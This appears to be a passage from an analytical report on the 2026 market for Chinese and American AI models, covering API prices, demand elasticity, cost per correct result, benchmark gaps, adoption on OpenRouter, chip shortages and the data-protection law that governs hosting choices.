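The evidence that state support lowered Chinese developers' costs is weaker. Minevich writes that it did, but he names no programme and gives no amounts. Cheap electricity or subsidised equipment could well have helped, and would be hard to see in a company's published prices. But with a gross margin above 80%, DeepSeek would hardly need a subsidy to sell tokens at its current prices.

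### Rising Chinese prices and falling American ones

DeepSeek warned customers in early August of a substantial price increase, as TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reported. From 16 August, V4 Flash's output price rose from $0.28 to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak times, and V4 Pro's rose from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak times. V4.1 Flash, released in September, was slightly cheaper than V4 Flash's new price, but its output still cost twice as much as V4 Flash's had in July.

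Other developers charged more for newer models. On Blanco's blended measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost 2.3 times as much as Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.3 cost 2.2 times as much as GLM-4.7. Customers cannot always keep using the older model. According to Kimi's *Model Pricing*, Moonshot plans to withdraw the whole K2 series from its API by the end of December. Customers who want to use K2 after that will have to find another host or run the weights themselves.

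The average price of Chinese models nearly doubled in 2026, to €1.80 per million tokens, according to a report by the state-affiliated research institute CAICT (cited in Dobler, 2026, *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr*). But MiniMax permanently halved the price of its M3, and in Singapore, Alibaba charged about the same for its newest large Qwen model as for an older one.

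Meanwhile, American developers were cutting their prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. In September it released GPT-6 Luna at less than half the reduced price. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at half the price of the previous version, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. In November Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

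In late July, OpenAI charged $6 per million output tokens for its small model, about 21 times DeepSeek's $0.28. By October, OpenAI charged $0.50, slightly less than DeepSeek's $0.60.

Some of the American cuts may be temporary. Google's price for Gemini 3.7 Flash, for instance, lasts only until 1 January 2027. Chinese prices could also rise further. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that developers have begun looking for ways to earn more from their models, including paid commercial licences.

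Open weights limit how far the price of an existing model can rise. SemiAnalysis estimates that a host can run GLM-5.3 on its own hardware for as little as $0.07 per million tokens. That figure is for agent work, which consists mostly of input, so the fairest comparison is with the $0.26 that Cloudflare charges for cached input. Cloudflare's price is already well above the estimated cost, so other hosts could undercut one that raised its price sharply. This limit applies only to weights already released under permissive licences. For a new model, the developer can charge more, restrict the licence or keep the weights to itself.

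Cheap models will therefore probably remain available, but there is less and less reason to expect them to be Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro is still much cheaper than American frontier models, but Kimi has already lost most of its price advantage.

### How much does price affect use?

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the price of each model on OpenRouter against its total use and fitted a line through the points. On that line, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which they took as a sign that demand is not very sensitive to price.

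If the line did measure demand, it would imply a price elasticity of about −0.06. An elasticity is the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. With a constant elasticity, a 90% lower price multiplies use by

0.1^(−0.06) ≈ 1.15

so customers would use only 15% more of a model that cost a tenth as much. With nothing else changed, 15% more use would have raised Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens from the study's average of 13% to less than 15%, yet in 2026 it passed 50%.

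The line does not measure demand, because it compares different models. An elasticity describes what happens when the price of one product changes and its quality stays the same. On OpenRouter, the more expensive models are usually better, and customers use better models more. The high price reduces use while the high quality increases it, and a line through all the models mixes the two effects:

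slope of the line = −e + b × s

Here e is the true sensitivity of use to price, b is how strongly use rises with quality, and s is how strongly quality rises with price. If e is 1.5 and b × s is 1.44, the line has a slope of −0.06, even though cutting any one model's price by 10% would increase its use by about 17%.

The study's examples show how much the result depends on which models one compares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small and old model, and had about 9,000 times as much use. A line through those two points would have a slope of about +2.5, which would imply that higher prices increase use. GPT-4 cost 17 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had less than a thousandth of its use, which gives a slope of about −2.7. Neither slope is an elasticity, and both differ from the nearly flat line that results from averaging over hundreds of such models.

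The direction of causation is also uncertain. The study used the price customers actually paid, which falls when they use the cache more. Heavy use of a model by agents can therefore lower its measured price.

DeepSeek's August price increase would allow a better estimate, because V4 Flash more than doubled in price while the model stayed the same. Researchers could compare its use before and after 16 August, but they would need to account for rival releases and for customers who moved to a cheaper host.

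Chinese models also improved, so the failure of the −0.06 estimate does not show that price alone caused the shift to them in 2026. Improvement can itself make customers more sensitive to price. A company that needs working software will not use a model that cannot write it, however cheap, but once two models can both do the job, a tenfold price difference is a strong reason to switch to the cheaper one.

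### The cost of a correct result

A business cares about what it pays for finished work, including failed attempts and the cost of finding out which ones failed. If it keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the average cost is

cost per success = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

In a hypothetical case, a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 85% of the time.

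| Cost of checking each attempt | Cost per success, cheap model | Cost per success, expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.83 | $5.88 |
| $2 | $4.17 | $8.24 |
| $10.30 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| $30 | $50.83 | $41.18 |

The cheaper model is the better choice when checking each attempt costs less than about $10.30, or roughly ten minutes of work at $60 an hour. An automatic test of a small software change costs almost nothing, so the cheaper model is clearly better for that task. A lawyer's close reading of a contract costs far more than either model, so the more expensive model's higher success rate is worth paying for.

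The formula assumes that checking catches every mistake. If some get through, the expensive model's advantage grows with the damage they cause. When the mistake is a wrong medical dose or a faulty payment system, that damage can matter more than the price of the tokens.

It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but the cheap model often fails on the same hard tasks each time. Suppose a company has 100 tasks. The expensive model can do them all, while the cheap model can do only 60, however many times it tries. The company could give every task to the expensive model, try the cheap model first and pass on its failures, or decide in advance which model gets each task.

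| Cost of checking each attempt | Expensive model only | Cheap model first | Sorted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $250 | $230 |
| $10 | $1,500 | $1,650 | $1,230 |

When checking is free, the company can halve its bill by trying the cheap model on every task first. Knowing in advance which tasks are hard saves only another $20. When checking costs $10, trying the cheap model first is the most expensive choice, because the company pays to check 40 attempts that fail, so identifying the hard tasks in advance saves significantly more.

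### Dividing the work between models

Many companies therefore send routine, easily checked work, such as sorting messages, to a cheap model and difficult or risky work to an expensive one. Minevich says that companies dividing their work this way save 60% to 90% on most of it, but he names none of them. Coinbase's experience suggests that large savings are possible.

OpenRouter's 2025 data show a similar division between kinds of work. The median price across categories was 73 cents per million tokens. Finance, health and academic work cost more, while role-play and translation cost less. Programming was close to the median, probably because it includes both small routine changes and very difficult problems.

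American developers encourage customers to divide work too, but among the models they sell themselves. Anthropic advises using Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most products and Opus for the most complex reasoning. It also recommends starting with Opus 5.5 rather than the more expensive Fable 5.2 for most everyday work. A customer who follows this advice can save money without using a Chinese model.

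In the first half of 2026, a company looking for a very cheap model for routine work would usually have found a Chinese one. Since September, GPT-6 Luna has been a serious alternative, and companies that already have an OpenAI account can switch to it especially easily. DeepSeek's very high token totals in November show that many developers still preferred its model at a similar price, so low cost cannot be the only reason they chose it.

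## Capability and the point at which a model is good enough

In late 2026, the best Chinese models roughly match the best American ones at some kinds of coding but trail them by several months across a broader range of work. Developers have nevertheless moved much of their traffic to Chinese models, probably because many tasks don't require the best model.

### The gap in points

Artificial Analysis combines scores on several benchmarks, or standard tests, into an index from 0 to 100. The table compares the best Chinese open-weight model with the best American model at five points in 2026. Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times, so scores in different rows are not on the same scale.

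| Date (2026) | Best Chinese open-weight model | Best American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 July | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| 27 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 19 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the last American score comes from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

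The gap quadrupled in four days in October because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the old version, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It was 11 points behind on version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of the index on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on.

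Kimi's fall is consistent with Moonshot having tuned the model to public tests, but that may not fully explain it. Version 5 also added harder coding and science tasks and dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Kimi had come third, only 20 points behind Opus 5.5's 1,866, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon lost three points with the move to version 5.

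Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, gives a more favourable picture. In July, Kimi K3 led its ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that visitors see, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, the expected share of comparisons that Kimi wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 57%

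so people would still have preferred Fable's page in more than four comparisons out of ten. The ranking also rewards pages that look good, which matters less for most other software.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also does well on coding tasks that are less visual. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and gave Kimi 67%, the highest score it had given any model at the time.

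Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, is further behind. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Opus 5.5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two other coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo's 65% and Kimi's 65.7% come from different tests, so they can't be compared. A company that wants the strongest open-weight coding model still has reason to choose a Chinese one.

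### How a score becomes a number of months

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April. Whether that is large depends on how fast models are improving, so analysts often convert score gaps into months of progress.

The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and allows for how hard each one is. In the kind of statistical model it uses, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

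score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50%, and a is how sharply scores rise around that point. Fitting all the benchmarks together puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different ones. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale and GPT-5.5 about 158.

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and looks for the last date on which the leading American model was no better. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi was five months behind on its first day. The lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and Epoch averages it over the whole period.

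Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For January to May 2026, it compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models trailed by four months and eight points. This is close to a comparison between China and the US because the best open-weight models in that period were Chinese.

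The second calculation used a more generous rule, so the drop from seven months to four does not show that China was catching up. The rule counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring a strictly higher score gives six months. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of eight points takes about seven months.

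The choice of tests matters even more. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on a preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). More than half of Artificial Analysis' index then consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi was strong. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

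This helps explain why experts disagreed so much about Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap with the U.S. had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the gap at four months or more, most likely six, and expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

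Long agent tasks can reveal differences between models that short questions don't, because errors accumulate. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 83 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, a private test built around office projects that would take people weeks. If one wrong step ruined a task of 83 steps, a model that got each step right 99% of the time would finish 43% of such tasks, and one that got 98% right would finish 19%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller. Kimi K3 also took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase.

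Chinese models most plausibly trail American ones by four to seven months in general capability in late 2026, although this estimate relies on ECI data that end in July. In some kinds of coding, the lag is a few weeks at most. These figures compare released models, which are the ones that matter to customers. American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead in research is probably longer.

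### The threshold account

One explanation for the growth of Chinese models is that each task requires a minimum quality. A model that falls short of it is useless for the task at any price. Improvement beyond that minimum adds little, so customers choose among adequate models by price, speed, data protection or habit. This explanation simplifies the earlier calculation of cost per correct result, in which a better model always has some advantage.

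If the account is right, adoption depends on how good Chinese models are rather than on how far they trail American ones. Even if the lag stays at six months, Chinese models become good enough for more tasks every month as both countries' models improve. The Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens could therefore rise from 13% to more than half without much change in the lag.

This account mostly fits what happened after DeepSeek released R1. Developers in 2025 used DeepSeek's models mainly for role-play and chat, so R1 was evidently good enough for conversation but not for repairing software. Chinese models took a much larger share of traffic in 2026, by which time they were better at coding. The account also fits R1's loss of many of its first visitors, since American chatbots were free too.

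Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model when it came out in July, but by October it was not among the five most used models on OpenRouter. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, also processed far fewer tokens there than DeepSeek's much cheaper V4.1 Flash. Most of the OpenRouter traffic went to a cheaper model, as the threshold account predicts, whereas Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption because people who use open models tend to pick the best one. Kimi did better when measured by spending on coding, where more customers presumably need a stronger model.

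In early July, GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model with a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, at $0.32 per task. Within a week, two American models matched that score at a lower price: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Yet Chinese models kept about half of OpenRouter's tokens in August and September, which suggests that price was not the only factor in choosing among models that were good enough. Customers may also have valued a choice of hosts or wanted to avoid the trouble of testing a replacement. These totals do not show what happened to GLM-5.2 itself.

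### Do users stay with the model that first solved their problem?

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used a model, then counted how many were active in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using the same model five months later. Far fewer of those who started later stayed. No monthly group of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick users stayed.

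The study's explanation is that some users have a hard task that no existing model can do. When a new model can do it, they build their software around that model and have little reason to switch. If so, the first model to do the task gains a lasting advantage, and a cheaper model that can do it later will mostly attract new work. That would fit Ramp's finding that growth in open-weight models had not reduced business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

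The retention data are weak evidence for this explanation, because the researchers could not see which tasks users had solved. People who try a model in its first month may be keener than those who come later. A customer who opened an account directly with Anthropic would also appear to have stopped using Claude. Even in the groups with the highest retention, about 60% of users had left by the fifth month, so the advantage of being first is limited.

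DeepSeek's models did not keep a stable group of early users, but some users came back. Activity among those who started with R1 in April 2025 rose again around the third month, and a July group for DeepSeek V3 showed a similar pattern. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their purposes. A free offer, or an app that changed its default model, could also have caused the rise.

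### What would count against the account

The threshold account can become impossible to disprove, since "other factors" could explain almost any choice. It does make some predictions that could turn out wrong:

- Customers should respond to price once several models are good enough. If DeepSeek's customers neither left nor moved to a cheaper host after its August price increase, price matters less than the account claims.
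- Companies that can check results automatically should move to a cheaper model that passes their checks. It would count against the account if many kept paying ten times as much for a stronger model on the same data and contract terms.
- A new American lead should not win back routine work. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a score 19 points above Kimi's, yet Chinese models had at least 58% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 6 December. This supports the account, but a few weeks is too short a period to settle the matter.

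Smaller models can also reach the threshold over time. According to Willison, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index in August, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna and one point less than the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. At one byte per parameter, the Qwen model's weights take up about 27 gigabytes, so a company can run it on a single high-end chip.

### Languages, speed and office software

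A business in Jakarta or Nairobi may care more about how well a model handles Indonesian or Swahili than about its physics score. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index is designed to compare languages. OpenRouter's data don't help much either, because about 83% of tokens in the 2025 study were from English prompts and only 1% from Thai ones. Buyers therefore have to test models on their own documents. If a model's weights are open, they can also train it further in the local language, as Japanese companies have done with Qwen and DeepSeek.

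Chinese models are not always slower. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 39 minutes for an average task in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, compared with 44 minutes for Fable 5.2. Moonshot also sells a faster version that takes about 17 minutes and costs twice as much for new input and output.

Reliability may be a bigger problem. About 5.6% of Artificial Analysis' requests to K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service appear to have failed. At that rate, an agent making 83 requests would hit four or five failures. Software can usually retry, but the delay may be too long for a customer-service system. Several older Kimi models had no failures, so heavy demand for the new one is a likely cause.

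Switching the model behind software is fairly easy, because Moonshot's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Willison could test Kimi with a tool made for any service that uses this format. Replacing an assistant in office software is harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the company's own tools for slides, documents and spreadsheets, but an employer that already uses Microsoft's or Google's office software gets that company's assistant in the same programs, often under the same contract. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 came first in July on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether agents can operate business software, but employers may still not have approved it for use.

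### Too few chips to serve everyone

Every request to a model needs computing power, and Chinese developers have much less of it than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison shows how far China is from matching the largest American projects, but not the ratio of total computing capacity between the two countries.

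A developer short of chips has to divide them between training new models, serving customers in China and serving customers abroad. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3, and its slow API was one reason the model took so long on AA-Briefcase. DeepSeek charges double during Chinese working hours, presumably because its computers are busiest then. A model may therefore be good enough and cheap enough for foreign customers but unavailable when they need it.

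Open weights avoid much of this limit because a foreign host can run the model on its own Nvidia chips, so Moonshot needs no additional computers when that host gains a customer.

Outside hosts cannot serve a model until they have its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. It opened the API for K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. For up to 12 days, when interest in a new model was greatest, Moonshot had to serve almost everyone itself. Even then, few hosts could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* also lists a licence specific to the model, so a host has to check the terms before selling access. Smaller models under standard licences, such as many of Alibaba's Qwen models, are much easier for foreign hosts to offer.

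## Where the data goes and whose law reaches it

A company choosing a model to handle confidential documents needs to consider who will receive the text of its requests and which governments can demand it, as well as price and quality. Both depend mainly on who runs the model, so the developer's nationality matters much less if another company hosts it.

Suppose a German company wants a DeepSeek model to summarize a contract that contains prices, trade secrets and the names of a customer's employees. It could use DeepSeek's own service, use an American cloud company that runs DeepSeek's weights in Frankfurt, or run the weights on its own machines. German authorities can demand the contract from the company in all three cases, so the table lists only other countries.

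| Path | Who can read the contract | Who might keep a copy | Other states that can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek and any company it shares data with | The same companies | China |
| American cloud in Frankfurt | The cloud company | The cloud company, if its terms allow | United States |
| The company's own machines | The company | The company | None, unless it has a foreign parent |

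### DeepSeek's own service

Under its current privacy policy, DeepSeek collects, processes and stores users' data in China, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. DeepSeek may also use users' text for training, although European users have a right to opt out. An early version of the policy let the rest of DeepSeek's corporate group use the data for purposes such as research, analytics and content moderation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*.

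South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, without their consent. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database, open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed users' conversations to Claude, including some that came through routers popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic competes with all three, but if the allegation is true, some text sent to Chinese developers is now within reach of both the Chinese and US governments.

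Chinese law gives the state broad access to data. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, but the article does not require court approval.

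China also has a Personal Information Protection Law, which covers foreigners whose data a company processes in China. People can ask the company to show them their data or delete it, and can sue if it refuses. They have much less protection against the state, because an agency does not have to tell them it has their data if telling them would hinder its work.

These laws set out what Chinese agencies can demand, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how often they demand foreign customers' data from it. A customer therefore has to judge the risk mostly from the legal powers and from how much harm a leak would do.

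### An American cloud in Frankfurt

If an American cloud company runs DeepSeek's weights, the contract goes to that company and not to DeepSeek. Depending on its terms of service, the company may keep a copy for a while to detect abuse or fix faults.

American law can reach data that an American provider stores in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. Congress passed the Act in 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to give prosecutors emails stored in Ireland, and the Act settled that question. Prosecutors normally need a warrant for the content of such data, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed intelligence agencies to target foreigners abroad without individual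 warrants.

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a foreign court order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, unless the regulation allows the transfer on other grounds. An American order could therefore leave a cloud company unable to comply with both American and European law. The CLOUD Act includes a procedure for challenging such orders, but it covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have a special agreement with the United States. By 2025 only the United Kingdom and Australia had one in force.

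If a cloud company deletes a customer's contract as soon as its model has summarized it, the company has no copy to hand over to a government later. Its data retention terms can therefore matter as much as the location of its servers. Encryption protects a document less well during this processing than in ordinary storage, because a model normally has to work on readable text.

Yuqi Cheng, a data engineer at the consultancy Sinolytics, says that Chinese providers' success in Europe will depend on compliance and on using European servers. Local servers could make compliance easier, but the Chinese government could still pressure the company that controls them.

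### European rules on transfers

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Under Article 45, companies can send data freely to a country if the European Commission has found its protection adequate. The Commission has made no such decision for China, so Article 46 requires other safeguards, usually standard contract clauses, and the people whose data is transferred must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. In a 2020 judgment on Facebook's transfers to the United States, the EU's Court of Justice added that the sender must check whether the destination country's laws make those clauses ineffective.

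The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek's transfers to China violated Article 46 of the GDPR, because DeepSeek had not shown that it protected German users' data to a European standard. Christakis argues that the Commissioner relied on the wrong rule. When people type into DeepSeek's app, they give their data directly to a Chinese company, and European regulators' own guidelines do not count that as a transfer. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including having a legal basis for using the data and keeping it secure.

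The German company cannot rely on this argument for its contract, because it is responsible for the employees' names in the document and the guidelines treat one company's disclosure of personal data to another company in China as a transfer. It would therefore need its own safeguards. The Dutch regulator has also warned users that other people's data could end up in China without those people's knowledge.

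The GDPR does not protect the prices and trade secrets in the contract unless they reveal something about a person, so the company has to rely on its confidentiality agreements to protect them. Removing the names before sending the contract to DeepSeek would solve much of the GDPR problem but leave the commercial secrets exposed.

### The company's own machines

A company that hosts a model itself doesn't send its data to the model's provider, and it keeps ownership of the systems that hold the data, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Data can still leave those systems if the model is connected to outside services. For example, an agent that searches the web for a clause may send part of it to a search company.

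Self-hosting can be very expensive for a company that uses a model only occasionally. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, reading a 20,000-token contract and writing a 1,000-token summary costs about a third of a cent. Hosting the same model takes an eight-chip server, which would cost about $630,000 a year to rent at $8.99 per chip per hour, the rate Zhou used for Nvidia's B300. That would buy 175 million summaries from DeepSeek. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model needs only one such chip, or about $79,000 a year, and may well be good enough for this job. A company that buys its chips could pay less over time, and would not have to trust the owner of a rented machine.

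The company also needs people who can keep the system secure. The problem Wiz found at DeepSeek was an exposed database rather than a flaw in the model, and a German company could make the same mistake. Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights on Hugging Face, but it did find altered versions that could run harmful code when loaded. Choosing the source carefully reduces that risk, but self-hosting cannot fix flaws in the weights, such as a tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

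### Bans on apps, government devices and weights

Most official action against Chinese chatbots has targeted DeepSeek. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) surveys these measures up to late January 2026. The table combines its findings with the announcement by Taiwan's digital ministry.

| Place | Date | Measure | Ground | Whom it covered | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
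| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Ban on processing Italian users' data | GDPR | The public | In force |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Personal information law | New users | Ended 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Request that Apple and Google consider blocking the app | GDPR and Digital Services Act | The public | Both declined; app available |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Ban on use | Information security | Government and critical infrastructure | No repeal reported |
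| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on use and removal of existing copies | National security | Government systems and devices | No repeal reported |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban on use | Cybersecurity | State administration | No repeal reported |

Only Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against DeepSeek's service for the general public. Italy's regulator objected that the company's privacy policy was available only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data and left users poorly informed. It also cited the GDPR's security requirements over the storage of data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that European law did not apply to it. It had removed its app from Italian app stores, but its website still worked. The regulator imposed the ban the day after DeepSeek's reply.

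DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended downloads at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative, published a Korean privacy policy and let users opt out of training. It also stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The app returned after ten weeks, although DeepSeek still stores data in China. South Korea relied on disclosure, consent and inspections, and did not require DeepSeek to keep the data in the country.

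Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea because the regulator there had a record of tough enforcement and the market may have mattered more to the company. They also note that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, so it may have been unable to deal with a dozen regulators at once. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the EU only in May 2025, a week after a Greek order to do so.

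Bans on government devices are more common and affect far fewer people. Belgium and the Netherlands also banned DeepSeek from civil servants' work devices, Japan restricted its use in ministries, and Denmark's parliament banned it from parliament-issued devices. Canada's chief information officer recommended that federal departments restrict it. A civil servant in any of these countries could still use DeepSeek on a private phone. Some authorities have only given advice. Lithuania's data protection inspectorate, for example, urged caution because DeepSeek did not explain clearly enough what it did with personal information.

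Few governments have restricted the weights. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that Indian servers could host DeepSeek's models after security checks, even though the finance ministry had told its staff not to use the chatbot on office devices. The main exceptions are American. The University of Idaho, citing federal requirements, banned DeepSeek's open weights from devices owned by the Department of Energy. In October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products over possible data transfers to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Kanchwala's *US Orders Ban On Chinese AI Technology Deepseek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' services built on DeepSeek's models. Such services need not send data to China, so data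 transfers alone would hardly justify including them, but the order also cited possible malware and vulnerabilities.

Chinese authorities have opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot let customers' data reach Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that the internet regulator had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

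### Do data concerns change what people use?

Concerns about data have changed company rules. Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank banned employees from using DeepSeek after Japan's government acted, and the telecoms companies Telstra, Optus and TPG did the same in Australia. Samsung and LG restricted it on their networks. Some public bodies also treat providers differently. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions lets staff use some language models on its devices but blocks DeepSeek.

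A company that rejects DeepSeek's service may still use its model weights. Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's service, yet began offering R1 on its Azure cloud in January 2025. Airbnb said it used Chinese models only through providers based in the United States. Developers on OpenRouter can often choose an American host for the same model, so Chinese models' high share of tokens there does not show that developers are indifferent to where their data goes.

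Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts with technology suppliers to specify the countries where the supplier will process and store data. The supplier must also give notice before changing them. This doesn't rule out Chinese providers, but it makes it hard for a bank to buy a service without asking where the data goes.

It is much harder to tell whether bans reduced use by the public. Christakis and Raj credit regulatory friction with keeping DeepSeek's share low in the West. But the app remained available in Germany and soon returned in South Korea, where people still use it very little. Good free American chatbots and general distrust of a Chinese service could also explain the low use. A better test would compare DeepSeek's traffic in Italy with its traffic in similar European countries before and after 30 January 2025. Even then,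 it would be hard to separate the effect of the ban itself from the effects of the app's removal and the publicity around the ban.

Christakis and Raj also point out that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and conclude that regulation had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's global growth. That figure counts downloads of model weights from Hugging Face, which the app bans did not cover. A company that stopped using DeepSeek's app and ran the model itself would have added to the downloads, so the increase is weak evidence of whether the bans worked.

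### The same objection to American providers

Europeans have raised similar concerns about American companies for years. In its 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice also struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American surveillance was too broad and Europeans had no effective remedy against it. The European Commission approved a replacement in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the American government would never obtain French data without French approval, but that this had never happened.

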